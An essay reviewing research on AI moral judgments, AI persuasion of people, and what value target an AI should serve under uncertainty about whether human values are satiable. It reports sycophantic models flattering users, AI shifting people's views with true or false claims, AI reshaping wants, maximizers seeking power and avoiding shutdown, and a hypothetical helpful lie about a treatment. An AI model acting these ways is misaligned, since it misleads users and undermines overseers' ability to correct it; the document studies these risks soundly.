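*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 language models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm that researchers also used with effective altruists and organ donors. Each model answered every question 60 times, in six wordings, because the way a question lists its options can affect a model's answer.

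The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7 for some of the models.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Fourteen models answered the questions on impartial beneficence consistently enough to be scored. Ten of them scored significantly higher than lay people, and two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, scored significantly lower. Most models were also less willing than lay people to accept harm. This combination looks more like the organ donors' scores than those of the effective altruists, who scored high on both impartial beneficence and willingness to accept harm.

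The larger models scored closer to lay people, so the lean towards impartiality may have faded as models improved. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released at least two generations since, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people consult now. A high score for impartial beneficence is also compatible with a low ceiling on value, as it is for effective altruists.

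Trolley cases give similar results. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would pull a lever to divert the trolley, and six would not push someone in front of it. Most philosophers give the same two answers.

Newer reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so Greene's account of deliberation suggests they might favour the greater good more often. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) compared two of them, o3 and o3-mini, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answer directly. All four are at least two generations behind OpenAI's current models. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, every model said yes at least 97% of the time. When he described the footbridge case in full and asked whether to push, o3-mini said yes 71% of the time and o3 43%, while GPT-4o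 and GPT-4o-mini never did.

This partly supports the prediction, but the models' answers changed so much with the wording that it is hard to attribute a stable moral view to any of them. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14% of the time when asked "Should I pull the lever?" and 99% of the time when asked whether pulling it was permissible. It often refused to answer the first question or gave no clear verdict. Nine days earlier, it had said yes to that same question 30% of the time.

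Models can also overreact to details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a case about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm. When the description spelled out the consequences, people's judgments shifted moderately, while some larger commercial models completely reversed theirs. The paper calls such behaviour "hyper-utilitarian". But models in the GPT-4 and Claude series also reversed completely when the description mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety, so they may simply give too much weight to whatever a prompt emphasizes. Someone who asked such a model for advice could get an answer that exaggerated the emphasis in her own account.

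Some results fit the contentment hypothesis better. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that most gave high priority to benevolence, security and self-direction, and low priority to power and achievement. An adviser with these priorities might well encourage people to care less about status. In this kind of questionnaire, benevolence mainly means caring for people one is close to, so a high score is not evidence of impartial concern.

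Few studies test how models' valuations change with quantity. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, shown one at a time. Their ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, ten times as much money makes the rating 2.3 times as high, and with 0.01 it makes the rating only 2% higher. A standard estimate for people, based on choices rather than ratings, is 0.88, which would make ten times as much money 7.6 times as valuable.

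These are predictions about feelings, and the sums are small. The models, like people, may also have had trouble judging a number with nothing to compare it to. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that language models naturally value things in proportion to their quantity. Models also may not act on the values they express. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' behaviour and their stated preferences, including preferences about how many lives to save.

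### What happens when models talk to each other

People could also ask several AI systems to discuss a question and report what they agree on. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes, and compared their ratings with those of a single copy. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ and two versions of Qwen, all from 2024 or early 2025. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to save several, all six models found the harm more acceptable after a discussion, as groups of people do. (For GPT-4.1, the change was only clear in groups of three.)

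Impartial beneficence matters more for the growth hypothesis, but the results for it are unclear. The paper reports that it rose in groups in the pooled data from all six models. Its figures for individual models seem to show a significant fall in three and no clear change in the others. The paper sometimes uses a minus sign for an increase, so the apparent falls may be rises. We can't conclude that discussion makes models more impartial.

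In one published discussion, the copies considered a case in which an enemy doctor forces a parent to choose which of two children he will experiment on, and will take both if the parent refuses. The first copy rated choosing a child 2 out of 7 for acceptability, and the second rated it 3. The ratings then climbed to 6 while the copies mostly praised and repeated each other's points, which suggests that they were doing something other than finding better arguments. In private afterwards, one of them went up to 7. Someone who read only the final verdict might think that two independent advisers had agreed.

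Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes conversations in which two copies of Claude talked freely, with no dilemma to solve. They usually began with philosophical questions about consciousness and their own existence, then moved on to effusive gratitude and spiritual or poetic themes. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached ideas such as cosmic unity, and some trailed off into silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

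Claude's drift looks much more like the contentment that some Buddhist texts describe than like a plan to fill galaxies with happy people. But nobody had asked the models what people should want, and Anthropic has since replaced those models. Two copies that keep agreeing can amplify a slight tendency in either direction, so their starting topic may matter more than any underlying view.

### What AI does to people's judgments and giving

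An AI's leanings affect idealized preferences only if they influence the people who use it. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o set up to reason either as a utilitarian or as a deontologist. People who talked to the utilitarian version became more inclined to favour the best overall outcome, and people who talked to the deontological version became more inclined to reject harm. Both changes remained two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas again without the AI.

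Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their previous answers. In a second experiment with 274 Americans, the utilitarian version again made people's answers to the dilemmas more utilitarian, but not their views on 11 policies, such as compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be. The deontological version did make people less favourable to nearly all the policies.

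A chatbot can also make the same person stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts for five minutes each with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. The chatbot argued for leniency if the person had given the act a high rating and for strictness if the rating was low. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 out of 9 to 4.4, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes lasted for two weeks.

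The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so some of this change could have happened anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than one that chatted about cats and dogs, so they may not have realized that it was trying to influence them.

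*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice changed users' judgments even when it came with no supporting reasons. People facing a hard dilemma may follow the advice because they welcome any way out. If so, the change in their judgment is little evidence of what they would want after weighing the reasons.

The evidence is better on whether AI can change what people do for strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, one generation behind Anthropic's current models, with 18 professional fundraisers. Participants had a text conversation with the AI or a fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers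 by 7 pence.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to give and could no longer detect an effect of either conversation. In related experiments on political attitudes, several AI models moved people's views by an average of 12.9 points out of 100. After a median of ten months, 1.9 points of that shift remained.

People who consult an AI every day might change more than people who have a single conversation with one. But these follow-ups are much longer than the two weeks in the studies of moral judgment, and they suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades. The changes also may not count as idealization, because hearing many claims, some of them false, is a poor substitute for having full information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, that false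 claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people could hardly tell them apart.

Other results are less favourable to growth:

- Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, found that written appeals by GPT-4.5 raised more for charity than appeals by people, but the differences were small and participants had only ten cents to give.
- *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that neither kind of advice changed what people did when they had a real incentive.
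- *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus, the opposite of what the growth hypothesis predicts.

Like the meditation experiments, these studies didn't vary how many people needed help. They do show that AI can persuade people in whichever direction its operator chooses. An AI that taught Epicurus's view that our natural desires are easily satisfied might be as persuasive as one that raised money for Save the Children.

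### A million years of reflection on demand

Forethought expects that advanced AI will eventually let each person run billions of simulated reflections, in which versions of her think for millions of years from different starting points and in different ways. These reflections could settle questions that are too hard for human philosophers and show her how much her conclusions depend on her starting point.

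If an AI simulates many versions of a person reflecting, whether the results push her towards maximizing depends on how she uses them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 simulated versions of a woman end up valuing r units of resources at r/(r + 1), and the other ten value them at r. If she follows the majority, 99 units will nearly satisfy her. If she averages all 1,000 utilities without rescaling them, 99 units are worth about 2 to her and a billion units about 10 million, so she will want almost everything she can get. If she acts only on what all 1,000 agree about, she will take more resources when she doesn't have to give anything up for them, but she won't know how much she should give up when she does.

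An AI adviser might recommend averaging because it seems the fairest method, and in this case the ten unusual versions would determine nearly all of the average. So how the results are combined can matter more than the million years of thought that produced them.

### Would people listen?

People may never use AI in this way. Forethought points out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone with an AI adviser could do the same. An environmentalist or a religious believer might let the AI question everything except their central commitment.

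Even someone who wants honest advice has to decide whether to look for an adviser that agrees with her decision or one that shares her reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction. An adviser that shared a woman's reasons for giving but reached a different conclusion could teach her something about her own values. She would be less likely to learn that she had made a mistake if she chose an adviser because it already agreed with her decision.

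Companies that compete for users have some reason to build chatbots that leave people's wants as they are. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence", found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, talking to a flattering model made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

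A person might also hear what her wiser self would say and choose not to act on it. Forethought suspects that most people would find such reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealized self as an unpleasant stranger. Explaining patiently might not help much, because an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not convince her in an afternoon. Forethought compares the difficulty to that of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

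People who already want to defer to a better-informed version of themselves are the most likely to follow such advice. Many of them may also care unusually strongly about consistency, as effective altruists seem to. If they came back from AI-assisted reflection wanting to fill galaxies with happy people, we would face the same selection problem as with effective altruists.

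## What should an AI that learns human values aim at?

People can ignore what their wiser selves would advise only while they make the decisions. If a very capable AI acts on their behalf, its developers have to choose which version of those people's wants it serves. If the developers are wrong about whether those wants are satiable, the AI could leave nearly everything undone or destroy things people love for a goal they don't share.

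### Four possible targets

The simplest target is what people want now. An AI with this target would provide health, comfort and safety, and most people might then ask for little else. If their considered values were linear, the AI would stop after achieving a tiny fraction of what they would care about.

An AI might change people's wants instead of meeting them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a record of satisfied users can't show whether a system respected their wants or shaped them. People who have learned to want little are the easiest to satisfy, so an AI could make people content by leading them to want less, without their having reflected on what they want.

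Developers could instead correct obvious mistakes first, like Fred's guess that the diamond was in box A. Such corrections reveal little about how people value very large numbers, so an AI that extrapolated linearly from their answers about small numbers could end up maximizing for people whose values have a ceiling.

With full extrapolation, an AI that mistook satiable values for linear ones would have a reason to dismantle a forest or a town whenever the same matter could support more happy lives elsewhere. The opposite mistake would leave billions of galaxies unused. Arbital's proposal limits the first danger by having the AI act only where most people's extrapolated wants agree. The AI would stop anyone from turning people into paperclips, but it wouldn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. If people disagreed about distant galaxies, it would presumably leave those alone too.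 This wouldn't be neutral, because people with linear values would lose almost everything, while people with satiable values would lose almost nothing.

The remaining option is to protect people's ability to keep deciding. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts this kind of target with extrapolated volition, because the target allows for many goals that change over time and doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent end point. This option doesn't assume either answer about satiability, but while people wait, the universe expands and galaxies move out of reach. That loss matters a great deal to people with linear values and hardly at all to people who need only one galaxy.

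Whatever people's values are, developers might also want to limit the AI's own goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits rather than maximizing one quantity. A thermostat does this with one variable, temperature. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a safety reason for limits: for a wide range of goals, a system that maximizes expected utility tends to seek power and avoid shutdown. If people had misjudged their own values, they could therefore correct a limited system more easily. But if they never corrected it, it would forgo whatever lay beyond its limits.

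### Who has agreed to what?

The best argument for present preferences is that actual people can consent to a plan or refuse it. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that extrapolated volition gives a hypothetical ideal state precedence over people's current, messy preferences. An AI might correctly predict that a woman would approve of dismantling her home town if she thought about it for a million years, but that would be little comfort to her if the AI dismantled the town now.

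More information may not produce agreement. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people were divided over AI guardrails because they disagreed about the acceptable risk of harm, which is a moral question rather than a factual one. It concludes that the principles for AI should ideally come from a fair and democratic process.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards that people negotiate and can justify to one another, instead of maximizing anyone's preferences. People who disagree about the value of a second trillion lives might still agree that nobody may dismantle an inhabited planet. The proposal still relies partly on idealization, because it allows an AI to follow norms people would hypothetically agree on where they haven't reached an agreement.

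Extrapolation could also go wrong without anyone noticing. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks build an AI to extrapolate their wishes, look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they can override the result, they may throw away moral progress, but if they don't look, a programming error could destroy their world. One suggested compromise would let a single person see the result and answer only yes or no. But that person might see a plan to fill the galaxies with happy people and be unable to tell whether it came from moral growth or a bug.

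The Greeks are also the best argument for idealization, because if they had programmed their own values into an AI, they would have preserved their mistakes. Present preferences include mistakes that people themselves recognize. Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out in *Position* that people say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so models trained on this feedback learn to flatter. *Justice After Identity* (2026) therefore treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do rather than as the final standard.

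Kazeev and Phan want competent systems that stay within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and they leave a wide range of disagreements about values to people. They don't conclude that an AI should act on extrapolated wishes. They would also forbid helpful lies. An AI that cared only about results might exaggerate how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. By the same reasoning, an AI that expected people to eventually embrace linear values would have to persuade them honestly.

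It is also unclear which changes in people's wants count as growth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that people can choose to change their values without learning anything new. Before an AI treated a woman's contentment as her considered view, it would need to rule out that she had stopped wanting things only because she couldn't have them.

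### Ninety-nine units out of a billion

Developers may not have to choose between satiable and linear values, because satisfying them takes very different amounts of resources. Suppose two groups share a billion units of resources. One group has satiable values, so that r units are worth r/(r + 1) to it, and the other has linear values.

| Units for the satiable group | Share of its possible value | Share of the linear group's possible value |
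|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 99.9999991% |
| 99 | 99% | 99.99999% |
| 500 million | almost 100% | 50% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 0% |

Giving the satiable group 99 units reduces what the linear group can achieve by only about one ten-millionth. Giving the satiable group half of the supply would gain it one more percentage point but halve what the linear group can achieve.

An AI that is almost sure people's values are linear can therefore set aside 99 units in case they are satiable. If it is almost sure that their values are satiable, it can make the same split, since people with satiable values would hardly miss the other 999,999,901 units. Acting on either guess alone risks losing nearly everything.

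In Forethought's version of this split, most people hold common-sense values and turn the Milky Way into the society they want. A smaller group of utilitarians gets all the other galaxies within reach. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, which is about 2,000 times smaller, as a share of what they could have, than 99 units in a billion. In *Moral Trade*, Ord uses that term for exchanges after which both sides think the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Such exchanges don't require either side to convince the other.

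### What would break the compromise

The split works only if the people who get the Milky Way don't mind what happens elsewhere. Suppose they value an outcome at g/(g + 1) − b/(b + 1), where g is the number of units they use well and b is the number of units anywhere that produce suffering. With 99 good units and no suffering, the value is 0.99. If one in a million of the linear group's units produces suffering, b is about 1,000 and the value falls just below zero.

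Forethought's *Better Futures* finds bounded views of this kind extremely demanding. About 10^22 stars are within reach. If a good society around one star achieves half of the possible value, a single star system's worth of bad lives would keep the whole future below half. People who care this much about distant suffering could still make a deal if the linear group agreed to prevent it, which might require that group to give up very little. But no such deal would satisfy people who want the other galaxies left untouched.

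A different problem arises when several groups have linear values. If one group wants as much bliss as possible and another wants as much wisdom, an even split leaves each with half of what it could have. They can do better only if some use of resources serves both goals. If a society of blissful and wise people achieved 80% of the possible value by each group's standards, both would prefer it to dividing the galaxies evenly. But Forethought doubts that such overlaps will be common, because the best way to produce one good is probably very specific. Groups with seemingly similar values may have the least to trade. For example, two religions that each want the universe filled with worship of their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

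Reflection might make compromise harder. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might make linear values, on which twice the resources are twice as good, much more common. If so, people whose wants were easy to satisfy together would end up competing for every galaxy. A reader commenting on Arbital argues that growing wealth can satisfy everyone who wants a happy, normal life, but that preferences about the world as a whole nearly always conflict, because satisfying each one takes resources.

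Threats could do even more damage than competition. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Threats could work especially well against people for whom things are already nearly as good as they could be, because they have little left to gain and may have a lot to lose.

The rules for bargaining can make this worse. Thomas Cederborg warned about a system in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail, and a note added to Arbital in 2023 accepts his warning. Suppose 1% of people would genuinely like to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would rather hand over the entire future, as long as it contained no hell, than let a dictator be chosen at random.

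Positional wants, which depend on how much other people have, would also undo the bargain. The Milky Way might give its inhabitants everything they could use, but some of them might still resent a minority that owned 19,999,999,999 other galaxies. If they wanted at least as many galaxies as that minority, they would need half of the total.

### Setting the shares under doubt

An AI may be unsure whether even a single person's values would be satiable or linear after reflection, and it then needs a way to weigh the possibilities. In the best-known method, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the AI scores each option according to each moral view, multiplies each score by the probability that that view is correct, and chooses the option with the highest total.

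Suppose the AI can secure 99 units for certain or take a 40% chance of a billion units and otherwise get nothing. Under satiable values, the sure option scores 0.99 and the gamble 0.4. Under linear values, they score 99 and 400 million. If the AI weights each view's scores by the probability that the view is correct, the gamble wins even if the linear view has only a one in 100 million chance of being correct. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this method can't avoid the problem by requiring every moral view to be bounded, because a person who is really uncertain can't rule out the unbounded ones.

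The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying the satiable scores by a trillion doesn't change how the satiable view ranks options, but it makes the sure option win at even odds between the two views. Baker notes that for any moral theory there is another that gives the same verdict in every case but assigns far higher stakes, and that it is hard to find grounds for rejecting the second theory.

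Normalizing means putting the views on a common scale before adding them up. If we set having nothing at 0 and having all billion units at 1 for both views, and treat the views as equally likely, the sure option averages about 0.495 and the gamble 0.4, so the AI chooses the sure option.

Forethought objects that this makes the linear view's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this scale would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in any decision about a fixed number of lives. It seems absurd that discovering more galaxies should reduce the weight of a view on which those galaxies have value.

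Other scales can reverse the advice. Forethought compares two plans. The safe plan has a 90% chance of a good but modest future. The bold plan has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Forethought divides its confidence equally among three views, one unbounded and two with a ceiling on how good a future can be. If each view's scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the safe plan scores much higher. If each view's scores have the same variance across possible outcomes, the plans score about the same. If the views are matched on judgments they seem to share, such as how bad suffering is, the bold plan scores much higher. Forethought finds the last two methods more plausible, and both give the unbounded view more influence than the first does.

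Baker thinks normalization fails for a different reason. Suppose someone is torn between Singer's demanding view of charity and Dudeism, a joke religion that advises people to take it easy. Far more seems to be at stake on Singer's view, so it should influence her more. But methods that give equal weight to equally likely views would let Dudeism influence her just as much.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) avoid measuring different moral views' stakes on a common scale. They give each view a share of a person's resources in proportion to her confidence in it, then imagine representatives of the views trading whenever both sides would gain. Multiplying one view's stakes by a trillion changes nothing, because its representative still has only its original share.

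In the simple case of a billion units, however, this method is generous to satiable values. At even odds, their representative starts with 500 million units, about five million times as many as it needs to reach 99% of their maximum value. Under r/(r + 1), every extra unit still adds a little value, so the representative wouldn't give any away without getting something in return. But it would trade most of them if the linear representative offered something else, such as a promise to prevent suffering everywhere or a better guarantee of safety for the nearest stars.

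The same bargaining rule can give satiable values half of the supply or almost none of it, depending on who owns what at the start. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If both sides start with nothing and the satiable side gets r units, that product is r/(r + 1) times the number of units left over. It is largest when r is about 31,600, which gives the satiable side 99.997% of its possible value and costs the linear side 0.003%.

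### Irreversible decisions

All of these bargains assume that someone still represents each kind of value when the bargaining takes place. Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, the views that matter most may be missing. Under majority rule, people with satiable values could also ban activities that they have no use for but a minority values highly. Superintelligent AI might enforce unbreakable contracts, which would allow trades over vast distances and times but could also bind people to deals they made before they understood their own values.

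The order in which an AI acts may therefore matter as much as its final target. Arbital describes extrapolated volition as too complicated for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that does limited tasks. Such a system could meet everyone's basic needs with a tiny share of the available resources while people kept arguing about the rest.

People with linear values would have good reason to accept the delay, even though they would lose galaxies. Suppose a century of discussion put a millionth of all available resources out of reach. By their own standards, the discussion would be worth it if it raised the chance of using the rest well by slightly more than one in a million. People with satiable values would lose almost nothing by waiting, provided that the AI had met their needs first and didn't use the century to change what they wanted.
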